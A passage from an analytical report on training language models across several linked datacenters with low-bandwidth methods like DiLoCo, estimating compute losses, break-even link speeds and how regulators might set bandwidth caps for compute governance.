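| 2.4 billion | 2 | −0.1% | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| 2.4 billion | 4 | +0.3% | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 2.4 billion | 8 | +1.1% | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 10 billion | 2 | −0.2% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
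| 10 billion | 4 | +0.3% | 1.06 | 1.11 |

The exponent of 21 also magnifies every error in the loss. For one replica at 10 billion parameters, the gap in loss between Charles and colleagues' two sets of predicted settings is equivalent to a 19% difference in compute. The two-replica Streaming DiLoCo test at 4 billion parameters raised the loss from 2.25 to 2.26, which is equivalent to needing about 1.10 times as much compute. Because the losses are rounded to two decimal places, the true multiplier could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.20.

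### A case with both factors measured

Kopyshevskiy and colleagues measured both training time over real links and loss for their 500-million-parameter model, with four replicas and H = 30. The losses give quality factors of 1.01 for DiLoCo without overlap and 0.98 for LACCO, which sends data while the chips compute.

| Link | DiLoCo, U | DiLoCo, E | LACCO, U | LACCO, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Gbps | 51% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.94 |
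| 1 Gbps | 68% | 0.69 | 97% | 0.95 |
| 5 Gbps | 91% | 0.92 | 97% | 0.95 |

LACCO's quality loss is equivalent to losing about 3% of compute, but on the slower links it saves far more than that in time. Even at 5 Gbps, it has a small net gain.

For larger models, utilisation can be calculated, but the quality factor has to come from tests on much smaller models. For the 405-billion-parameter model at two sites, with a 26-second step, H = 100 and no overlap, a 10 Gbps link gives 80% utilisation. If the quality factor is 0.91, as in the 4-billion-parameter test, E is about 0.73. With the same quality factor, E is 0.89 at 100 Gbps and 0.26 at 1 Gbps.

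### The cost of adding replicas

In Charles and colleagues' joint fit, loss is proportional to N^(−0.0985)·M^0.0116, where M is the number of replicas. To cancel the factor M^0.0116, the developer must increase N by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118. Compute grows with the square of N, so reaching the same loss with M replicas takes about M^0.24 times as much compute as with one (the exponent is 0.236 before rounding).

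Epoch AI estimates a compute multiplier of 1.5 for eight nodes and, naively, 6 for 10,000. The two estimates are consistent if each doubling of the number of nodes raises the compute needed by the same factor. Eight nodes is three doublings, so the factor is 1.145, and 10,000 nodes is about 13.3 doublings, which gives 6.0. The multiplier for M nodes is then M^0.195.

| Replicas | Compute cost, joint fit | Q, joint fit | Compute cost, Epoch AI's rate |
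|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 1.63 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 1.72 |
| 23 | 2.09 | 0.48 | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 6.0 |

The three compute multipliers for eight replicas are 1.25 from the 2.4-billion-parameter measurement, 1.5 from Epoch AI and 1.63 from the joint fit. They differ partly because Epoch AI and the joint fit both use one replica as the baseline, and on that baseline the 2.4-billion-parameter model's multiplier is 1.36. The remaining difference comes mostly from model size. The joint fit applies the same replica penalty to every model from 35 million parameters up, although the measured penalty shrinks as models grow. Epoch AI cites Charles and colleagues' loss tables for its 1.5 without showing the calculation, but those tables give a similar figure at 550 million parameters.

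The measurements above 2 billion parameters are better evidence for a large run than either formula. At 10 billion parameters, four replicas needed 1.11 times the compute of one, while the joint fit predicts 1.39 times. Two replicas needed no measurable extra compute, while the fit predicts 1.18 times.

For thousands of replicas, both formulas are probably too optimistic about small models. In Cagnasso and colleagues' tests with 134 million parameters, 32 replicas had a loss 11% higher than data-parallel training. That is equivalent to needing about 9 times the compute, which is more than the joint fit predicts for 10,000 replicas. With 551 million parameters and a longer run, 16 replicas needed about 1.25 times the compute, compared with 4 times for the smaller model. The replica count is therefore a poor guide to the extra compute without the model size and run length.

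The compute multiplier depends on run length because DiLoCo starts slowly. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) found that several replicas synchronising every 50 steps were less compute-efficient than data-parallel training early in the run. After 44,000 steps, the model trained with eight replicas was still significantly worse than a data-parallel model trained for the same number of steps, and it used compute less efficiently than the model trained with four replicas. Converting the loss at that point would overstate the compute multiplier for a longer run.

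### How the exchange rate changes for larger models

The exponent of 21 comes from models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, and the loss curve flattens above that size. Between Charles and colleagues' data-parallel runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters, the loss fell as N^(−0.068), which gives an exponent of about 29. With that exponent, a 1% rise in loss takes 1.34 times the compute to offset, and the compute multiplier for four replicas at 10 billion parameters rises from 1.06 to 1.09. Poor tuning of the 10-billion-parameter baseline may have exaggerated the flattening.

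If the slope at frontier scale were half the fitted value, offsetting a 1% rise in loss would take 1.52 times the compute. The earlier estimate for eight replicas at 240 billion parameters was a loss increase of 0–1%. That range corresponds to a quality factor of 1.0 to 0.81 at the fitted slope, or 1.0 to 0.66 at half that slope. So if the slope falls as models grow, a constant percentage increase in loss takes more compute to offset.

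### Which single-site run to compare with

The multiplier depends on how well the single-site run is trained. In the first table, two replicas beat data-parallel training at 2.4 billion parameters, so Q is above 1 and training over the link appears to save compute. But one DiLoCo replica, which a single-site developer can also use, needs about 8% less compute than data-parallel training for the same loss, so the last column is the fairer measure of the efficiency lost by adding sites.

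The same applies to better optimizers. Horoi and colleagues found that, with eight replicas and the same total FLOP, IsoLoCo, MuLoCo and a combination of the two all had losses more than 2% below DiLoCo's. At the fitted exchange rate, a 2% lower loss is worth about 1.5 times the compute, as much as Epoch AI's penalty for eight nodes. Horoi and colleagues' model had only 178 million parameters, though. A single site could also switch to Muon, so MuLoCo should be compared with Muon at one site. Comparing it with AdamW at one site would credit the multi-site method with the optimizer's gain.

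Batch size raises the same problem in data-parallel training. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design has an E of about 0.95 relative to one campus using the same batch of 1.1 billion tokens, but E would be about 0.48 relative to a campus using much smaller batches, by Bergsma and colleagues' formula. The two figures would be much closer under Schaipp's estimate of the best batch size.

The sensible baseline for a rule-maker is the best run the developer could do at one site with the same chips. That run would use the outer momentum, the better optimizer and the better batch size, and comparing against it gives the lowest multiplier. Most published comparisons use a weaker baseline.

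### Why benchmark scores can hide the cost

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports data-parallel runs at three model sizes, which can be used to convert benchmark scores into compute. From 2 to 5 billion parameters, compute rose 6.9-fold and the average text score rose from 55.1 to 62.5. From 5 to 9 billion, compute rose 3.5-fold and the score rose to 67.8. At these rates, a 1.25-fold increase in compute adds about 0.9 points on the text benchmarks and, by the same method, about 1.25 points on the vision benchmarks.

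On text, eight replicas scored 0.7 points lower than data-parallel training at the smallest size and 0.3 and 0.2 points higher at the other two, so the average difference was about zero. On vision, they scored 1.2 points lower on average, which is equivalent to needing almost 1.25 times as much compute. The text benchmarks therefore suggest that the extra replicas carry no compute penalty, while the vision benchmarks suggest the same penalty that Charles and colleagues measured in the loss.

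Neither result is precise enough to settle the question. With 16 replicas, changing only how the syncer averaged the embeddings moved the text score by 1.8 points, equivalent to about 1.6 times the compute. Variation of that size could easily hide a penalty of 1.25, and might hide even Epoch AI's 1.5.

A hidden penalty would still matter after fine-tuning. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper compares its fine-tuning results with those of another group, whose version of DiLoCo did worse than data-parallel training in pre-training and stayed worse afterwards. The paper concludes that fine-tuning does not close a gap left by pre-training.

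### Multiplying separate quality factors

The same settings often affect both U and Q, so the two numbers should come from the same run. In the Decoupled DiLoCo test on mixed hardware, merging as soon as one replica reported, without a grace window, raised goodput from 84% to 100% but cut the text score by three points, which is equivalent to losing about half the compute. With Q measured relative to the run that waited for all eight replicas, the change lowered E from 0.84 to roughly 0.46. Combining the 100% goodput of one run with the quality of the other would give an E that neither run achieved.

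Splitting Q into further factors is riskier. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, builds a multiplier for a developer who hides a training run from regulators by spreading it over many small nodes with 100 Mbps internet connections. Each node has at most the computing power of 16 H100 chips. His efficiency factor is a product of:

- An interval factor, 1 − α·log10(H), where α shrinks as the model grows. For a 250-billion-parameter model α is about 0.05, so H = 50 gives 0.91.
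- A compression factor, set at 0.99 for traffic compressed 150-fold.
- A replica factor, between 0.15 and 0.90 in most of his runs, which is usually the largest loss.

He adds a fourth factor when a replica is split across several nodes. The table covers his three "flat" runs, in which all nodes synchronise with one another directly rather than in groups. It compares the product of his factors with the quality factor from Charles and colleagues' joint fit.

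| Nodes | Model | H | Rahman's combined factor | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 billion | 18 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 160 billion | 19 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 34 | 160 billion | 19 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

If α is about 0.05 for these models too, removing the interval and compression factors leaves replica factors of roughly 0.86, 0.64 and 0.40, close to the joint fit. But Charles and colleagues measured their replica penalty at H = 30, so it already includes 30 steps of drift between replicas, and multiplying it by a separate interval factor counts some of that drift twice. The effects of replica count and interval are also linked in their data, where the loss rose more slowly with H for one replica than for several.

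The 4-billion-parameter test, which used two replicas, H = 100 and 4-bit traffic, supports this. Its combined quality factor was about 0.91, whereas Rahman's factors for two nodes at H = 100 would give about 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.86 = 0.77, even with the α of a much larger model. He describes his extrapolations as typically pessimistic, and for a few large sites they seem to be. His compression factor may be too optimistic, because he based it on Covenant-72B, whose benchmark comparisons were too loose to distinguish a small penalty from a large one.

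Rahman's model also includes a correction for small nodes, which have too little memory for a large model. The developer instead trains a smaller one on far more tokens than is efficient. In the 34-node run, the developer trains a 160-billion-parameter model on seven times the usual number of tokens, which multiplies the effective compute by another 0.63. Combined with the efficiency factor of 0.37, this leaves 23% of the compute. For 625 nodes training a 250-billion-parameter model, only about 5% is left. Sites with hundreds of megawatts don't need this correction because they can hold any current model.

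### Combining pre-training and reinforcement learning

The figures so far cover pre-training, which Rahman calls the hardest phase to distribute. A full run also includes reinforcement learning, whose rollouts need far less bandwidth. To combine the phases, suppose a single-site run would spend a share s₁ of its compute on pre-training and s₂ on reinforcement learning. Each phase takes 1/E times as long as it would at one site, so

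E for the whole run = 1 / (s₁/E₁ + s₂/E₂).

The slowest phase dominates the total time, so averaging the multipliers directly gives too high an answer.

Pre-training the 405-billion-parameter model at two sites, with 26-second steps, H = 100, 4-bit traffic and full overlap, needs 0.62 Gbps for 100% utilisation. The quality factor is again 0.91, so the multiplier at that bandwidth is 0.91. For reinforcement learning, Ruan and colleagues' multi-region runs came within about 9% of an ideal single datacenter's throughput, which also gives a multiplier of about 0.91. Their models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the figure excludes any loss of quality from old weights.

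| Inter-site bandwidth | Pre-training, U | Pre-training, E | Whole run, half RL | Whole run, 80% RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 Mbps | 100% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 310 Mbps | 50% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 62 Mbps | 10% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The reinforcement-learning figure could plausibly hold in the last row. If weight changes are as sparse as in Fireworks AI's trillion-parameter example, refreshing a rollout site every four steps would take about 54 Mbps for a model of this size. The rollouts would then be up to eight steps old, the limit that Miahi and Belilovsky cite.

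The half-and-half run at 62 Mbps has a multiplier of 0.17, a third of the simple average of the multipliers for pre-training (0.09) and reinforcement learning (0.91), because pre-training is half the compute but takes up 91% of the running time. A larger share of reinforcement learning raises the multiplier, but even at 80% the run takes three times as long as it would at one site.

Asynchronous reinforcement learning adds computing because, as Epoch AI points out, the trainer must run each rollout through the newest weights again before learning from it. Developers with a single site often train asynchronously too, so only the extra computing that a single site could have avoided counts as a loss from limited bandwidth.

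The formula assumes that the developer divides its compute the same way regardless of the link's bandwidth. But a developer with a 62 Mbps link would probably pre-train a smaller model and use more of its compute for reinforcement learning, or use the idle chips to generate rollouts and synthetic data for another model. The multiplier for the original run would then understate the chips' useful work, though the developer would also have given up the model it set out to train.

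## The bandwidth at which several sites stop being worth using

A developer can lose a lot of compute to a slow link between sites and still do more useful training than it could without the link. Eight sites with an effective-compute multiplier (E) of 0.5 do as much useful training as four sites with no losses. Whether that makes the eight sites worth using depends on what the developer could have built instead.

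If the power supply or a rule limits the size of each site, the developer must choose between linking M sites and training at one of them alone. Linking is worthwhile when M × E, the number of *single-site equivalents* that the linked sites deliver, is above 1. At the break-even bandwidth, M × E equals 1.

If the developer could put all the chips in one place, the alternative to linked sites is a single cluster with the same total compute. The linked sites provide less effective compute, because their multiplier is below 1, but they can be ready sooner. The compute of frontier runs grows about fivefold a year, so a developer who waits for one big campus falls behind. At that rate, eight sites with a multiplier of 0.61 are as good as a campus that opens just under four months later. With a multiplier of 0.95, they only match a campus that opens 12 days later.

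Securing power can easily cause delays of that length. Epoch AI cites an estimate that existing American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts to datacenters that agree to reduce their power use for 22 hours a year, but this capacity is scattered across the country. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

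### How much idle time the sites can afford

The first comparison gives a simple threshold. Since E = U × Q, linking pays off when M·U·Q is above 1. With Q = M^(−0.236), from the joint fit by Charles and colleagues, that means

U > M^(−0.764).

The penalties measured in the larger models were smaller than the fit predicts, and the table also gives the threshold for these measured penalties. The figures for two and four sites come from 10-billion-parameter models, and the figure for eight comes from a 2.4-billion-parameter model.

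| Sites | Q, joint fit | Lowest U that pays off, joint fit | Lowest U that pays off, measured penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 59% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 35% | 28% |
| 8 | 0.61 | 20% | 17% |
| 23 | 0.48 | 9% | |

To be worth using, two sites have to keep their chips busy more than half the time, while eight can leave theirs idle for almost 80% of it. Eight sites can still need a faster link, because with the same total batch they finish computing each step four times as fast as two. In the 405-billion-parameter example below, with the method that sends the least data, two sites break even at about 90 megabits per second (Mbps) and eight at about 130.

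### Eight sites training a 405-billion-parameter model

Suppose eight equal sites together have the computing power of Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B, so each has about 2,000 H100 chips. They take 26 seconds to compute each step. The table shows how many single sites' worth of training they deliver at four bandwidths. If the value is below 1, one site alone would do better.

| Inter-site bandwidth | Synchronising every step | DiLoCo, H = 100 | DiLoCo, H = 100, overlap and 4 bits |
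|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | 2.3 | 4.8 | 4.9† |
| 10 Gbps | 0.3 | 3.9 | 4.9† |
| 1 Gbps | 0.03 | 1.4 | 4.9† |
| 0.1 Gbps | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.8† |

The first two methods use 16-bit numbers and stop computing while they send. If computing and sending overlapped perfectly, data-parallel training would do the work of 3.2 sites at 100 Gbps instead of 2.3, and it would overtake DiLoCo at about 150 Gbps.

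In this table, DiLoCo never delivers more than 4.9 sites' worth of compute, however fast the link, because Q is 0.61 for eight replicas. At 10 Gbps, plain DiLoCo loses 39% of its compute to lower quality and 20% of the rest to waiting. The version with overlap reaches full utilisation at 0.62 Gbps, so the link slows it only below that bandwidth.

The evidence behind the cells varies in quality. The data-parallel column is calculated from the time to compute and the time to send. Researchers have tried the settings in the plain DiLoCo column together, in INTELLECT-1, which was trained with H = 100 on up to 14 nodes, but that model had only 10 billion parameters and no matched baseline. The dagger marks extrapolation in both the settings and the model size. Controlled tests of overlap and 4-bit traffic at H = 100 used two or four replicas, and Google's tests with eight replicas used H = 24.

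The last column also assumes that the sites round their partial sums to 4 bits at each hop of the ring. Without this rounding, full utilisation would require about 2.2 Gbps, and the column's value at 1 Gbps would fall from 4.9 to 2.2.

### The same calculation at 10 gigawatts

With H = 100, 4-bit numbers and full overlap, Epoch AI's 23-site design would need 0.6 Tbps between neighbouring sites for full utilisation.

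| Inter-site bandwidth | Synchronising every step | DiLoCo, H = 100 | DiLoCo, H = 100, overlap and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Pbps | 22 | 11† | 11† |
| 100 Tbps | 6.8 | 10.7† | 11† |
| 10 Tbps | 0.9 | 8.9† | 11† |
| 1 Tbps | 0.1 | 3.2† | 11† |
| 100 Gbps | 0.01 | 0.4† | 1.8† |

DiLoCo is better than data-parallel training only below about 220 Tbps, because its fitted penalty for 23 replicas is more than half the compute. A cap of 1 Tbps is 1/6,000 of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design, but it would still leave the developer with half the useful compute, equivalent to 11 average sites of about 430 megawatts each.

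Every DiLoCo figure here extrapolates far beyond the controlled tests in both model size and number of replicas. The figures in the data-parallel column are more reliable, but they assume the batch of 1.1 billion tokens and give the efficiency loss relative to a single campus using the same batch.

### How the best interval changes with bandwidth

In the 405-billion-parameter table, the method that uses the least bandwidth falls from the equivalent of 4.9 sites at 1 Gbps to 0.8 at 100 Mbps. The drop is this steep because H, the number of training steps between synchronisations, is fixed at 100. A developer with a slower link would synchronise less often.

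With full overlap, the best interval is roughly the shortest one the link can keep up with. A shorter interval leaves chips idle in proportion to the shortfall, and a longer one lowers quality without saving any time. For the eight sites, the best interval in steps is 62 divided by the bandwidth in Gbps.

The effect of longer intervals on efficiency is uncertain, but a 2023 DiLoCo test gives a rough estimate. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased the loss by about 1%, which is equivalent to wasting about 20% of the compute, or about 16% for each tenfold increase in H. The next table applies this rate above H = 100.

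| Bandwidth | Interval that fills the link | Single-site equivalents at H = 100 | Single-site equivalents at the longer interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 62 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 300 Mbps | 210 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 100 Mbps | 620 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 30 Mbps | 2,100 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 Mbps | 6,200 | 0.08 | 3.6 |

The last two rows are hard to believe. At H = 6,200, the run of about 240,000 steps would include only 38 synchronisations, and DiLoCo did poorly in small tests with fewer than 50. Models of about a billion parameters already showed a visible penalty at H = 500. If long intervals did work as well for large models as the table shows, cutting the bandwidth a hundredfold would lose only about a quarter of the useful compute.

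A more cautious assumption is that the developer can't go beyond H = 1,000. The sites would then stay fully busy down to 62 Mbps. Below that, their output would fall in proportion to the bandwidth, and they would break even at about 15 Mbps.

A developer on a very slow link could also train on fewer sites. At 100 Mbps and H = 100, eight sites together deliver only 0.8 times as much training as a single site, while two sites deliver 1.1 times as much, because two sites need less bandwidth to stay busy and have a smaller quality penalty. The other six could generate rollouts or synthetic data.

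### The case that a commercially achievable cap costs little

A 10 Gbps business connection is far faster than the 0.62 Gbps that eight sites need in the last column of the first table. Even the 10-gigawatt design would need less than one 800 Gbps wavelength on an optical fibre. If the methods work at these sizes, a cap that still allowed ordinary commercial links would not slow the developer's training.

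The quality penalty would then account for the remaining drop from 8 sites' worth to 4.9, and the joint fit probably overstates that penalty. Charles and colleagues' measurement for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters implies 5.9 sites' worth. If the penalty at frontier scale is between zero and 1% of the loss, the figure is between 6.5 and 8.

Longer training also seems to help. Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25, 100 and 250 billion tokens, using two replicas, H = 100, 4-bit traffic and one step of overlap. The loss was 0.01 lower than with data-parallel training at 25 and 100 billion tokens, and the same at 250 billion.

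Their estimate of training time in the same experiment is less convincing. They put the shortest run at 0.88 hours over a 1 Gbps link, compared with 0.67 hours on an infinitely fast one, so the two sites would do the work of 1.5. But they also report that the run exchanged 1.1 terabytes, which would take 2.4 hours at 1 Gbps, or 1.2 hours if the total counts both directions. The two sites would then do the work of 0.6 or 1.1 sites, close to break-even. This is an unusually demanding case, because a tiny model on fast chips needs to synchronise every few seconds.

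For a dense model, size cancels out of the matching bandwidth, so a larger model does not by itself need less bandwidth, although Douillard and colleagues argue that it can, because the computing in each step grows faster than the data the sites exchange. Their simulated requirement stays between 1 and 5 Gbps for models from 1 to 100 billion parameters, partly because larger models have more fragments.

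*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* makes a stronger argument about scale, that the largest runs would gain the most from low-bandwidth methods and also come closest to matching the model quality of data-parallel training. Its tests support this up to 9 billion parameters. Scher and Thiergart also expect training across datacenters to be viable for at least some developers, partly because cloud companies are investing heavily in the links between sites.

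### The case that the loss is larger

The main objection is that nobody has tested these methods at the sizes that matter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey of decentralised computing, finds promising results for models of a few billion parameters but no clear measurements of how the overhead changes with model size and distance. It adds that industry demonstrations don't usually report how much computing and communication they used in total. Even the most detailed efficiency model, by Rahman, relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Douillard and colleagues themselves call scaling up the number of replicas the most needed next step.

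Transformer infers from developers' behaviour that the loss is substantial, since they keep trying to build giant datacenters despite the difficulty of finding power for them. This is weak evidence about the links, because Epoch AI gives several other reasons to prefer one campus:

- Each long link adds a point of failure, and spreading a run over many sites complicates scheduling and the saving of checkpoints.
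- The developer has to deal with different permits, rules and labour markets at each site.
- A single campus can run any training method, including future ones that need much more communication.

Transformer also quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its datacenters. If Microsoft is spending this much on links, it probably thinks multi-site training is worthwhile, but it may also be buying them to avoid the quality penalty of methods like DiLoCo.

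Engineering losses are better documented. INTELLECT-1 took about 40% longer than its step and synchronisation times imply. The unevenly matched pair of supercomputers was far below break-even for reasons unrelated to bandwidth.

If the quality factor in the 405-billion-parameter example were half the fitted value, and interruptions wasted as much time as they did in INTELLECT-1, eight sites on a fast link would do the work of about 1.7 sites instead of 4.9. The developer might not think that gain over one site worth the extra work. Both assumptions seem too pessimistic for eight dedicated sites and a skilled team.

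### What each reading implies for the level of a cap

The optimistic and pessimistic readings differ by a factor of about five in how much useful compute eight well-linked sites deliver. They differ by the same factor in the break-even bandwidth, which is inversely proportional to the quality factor. The choice of method matters far more, as the next table shows. The table uses the joint fit throughout, and its last row includes the extra 16% discount for the longer interval.

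| Method | Break-even, eight sites, 405 billion parameters | Break-even, 23 sites, 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits, no overlap | 36 Gbps | 11 Tbps |
| H = 100, 16 bits, no overlap | 640 Mbps | 240 Gbps |
| H = 100, 4 bits, full overlap | 130 Mbps | 55 Gbps |
| H = 1,000, 4 bits, full overlap | 15 Mbps | 6.5 Gbps |

A rule-maker who doubts that low-bandwidth methods work at scale might cap the eight sites at 640 Mbps, where plain DiLoCo breaks even. If the developer got overlap and 4-bit traffic to work, the cap would not slow the run, because that method needs only 620 Mbps. The eight sites would do the work of 4.9 sites, or more if the penalty is smaller than the fit predicts. A rule-maker who expects the methods to work would need a cap below 130 Mbps, or below 15 Mbps to allow for longer intervals between synchronizations.

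Such a cap begins to interfere with ordinary business. Based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of the text traffic for 128 chips, 2,000 chips answering users' questions would receive about 11 Mbps. Images take much more bandwidth. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's four-GPU prototype, generating one image every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second, or 5.6 Mbps. If that traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a 2,000-chip site generating images would need far more than the 620 Mbps that keeps the training run fully busy. Compressing the images would help, but a cap low enough to stop the best training methods might still require exemptions for some services.

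Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 to 10 Mbps on traffic between servers inside a datacenter, which would make training any model too large for one server impractically slow. The same cap per server on traffic leaving the site would restrict training much less. At 10 Mbps per server, a site with 250 servers of eight chips each could send 2.5 Gbps, four times as much as the least bandwidth-intensive method needs.

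They also tested DiLoCo with H = 500 on an 8-billion-parameter model. It cut the traffic between the two servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second triggered an alert set at 1 megabyte per second. Overlap would have spread out those bursts. Their limit on total volume, 2 gigabytes per hour, would be harder to avoid. It equals an average of 4.4 Mbps.

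Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a developer could compensate for a bandwidth cap by training for longer, but argue that reasonable limits would slow training by about 100 times. For the eight linked sites at H = 100, with 4-bit traffic and full overlap, a slowdown that large would require a cap of about 6 Mbps. At H = 1,000, the cap would have to be 0.6 Mbps, which is well below the site's text traffic.

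### Why the cap should scale with each site's compute

A saturated link of bandwidth R limits the sites' combined useful computing to 6·B·H·R/b, however many chips they have. To beat a single site with useful speed f, the linked sites need that limit, multiplied by Q, to exceed f. The break-even bandwidth for a dense model with full overlap is therefore

R = f·b / (6·B·H·Q).

If the batch stays the same, putting ten times as many chips at each site raises the break-even bandwidth tenfold. This explains most of the difference between the two columns in the last table, because each site in the 10-gigawatt design is about 300 times as fast as one of the 2,000-chip sites. The mixture-of-experts model multiplies the traffic by 18 and the larger batch divides it by 16, so these two effects nearly cancel.

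A fixed cap therefore affects large and small sites very differently. At 130 Mbps, with H = 100, 4-bit traffic and full overlap, eight 2,000-chip sites together train only as fast as one of them working alone. Eight 200-chip sites would train as fast as 4.9 such sites, and eight 20,000-chip sites only a tenth as fast as one. In effect, the cap limits linked training to about the speed of one 2,000-chip site. This is sensible if the rule-maker wants an absolute limit on the size of training runs. But if the rules allow much larger single sites, the same cap would restrict their ordinary traffic far more than it needs to, since a site that serves users needs bandwidth roughly in proportion to its chips.

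With the same batch and method, a cap of 130 Mbps for every 2,000 H100 chips, or about 65 kilobits per second per chip, would give sites of any size the same break-even point. It would also remove a reason to register one campus as ten small sites to get ten full allowances. Larger runs can use larger batches, though, so the allowance per chip would have to fall somewhat as sites grow.
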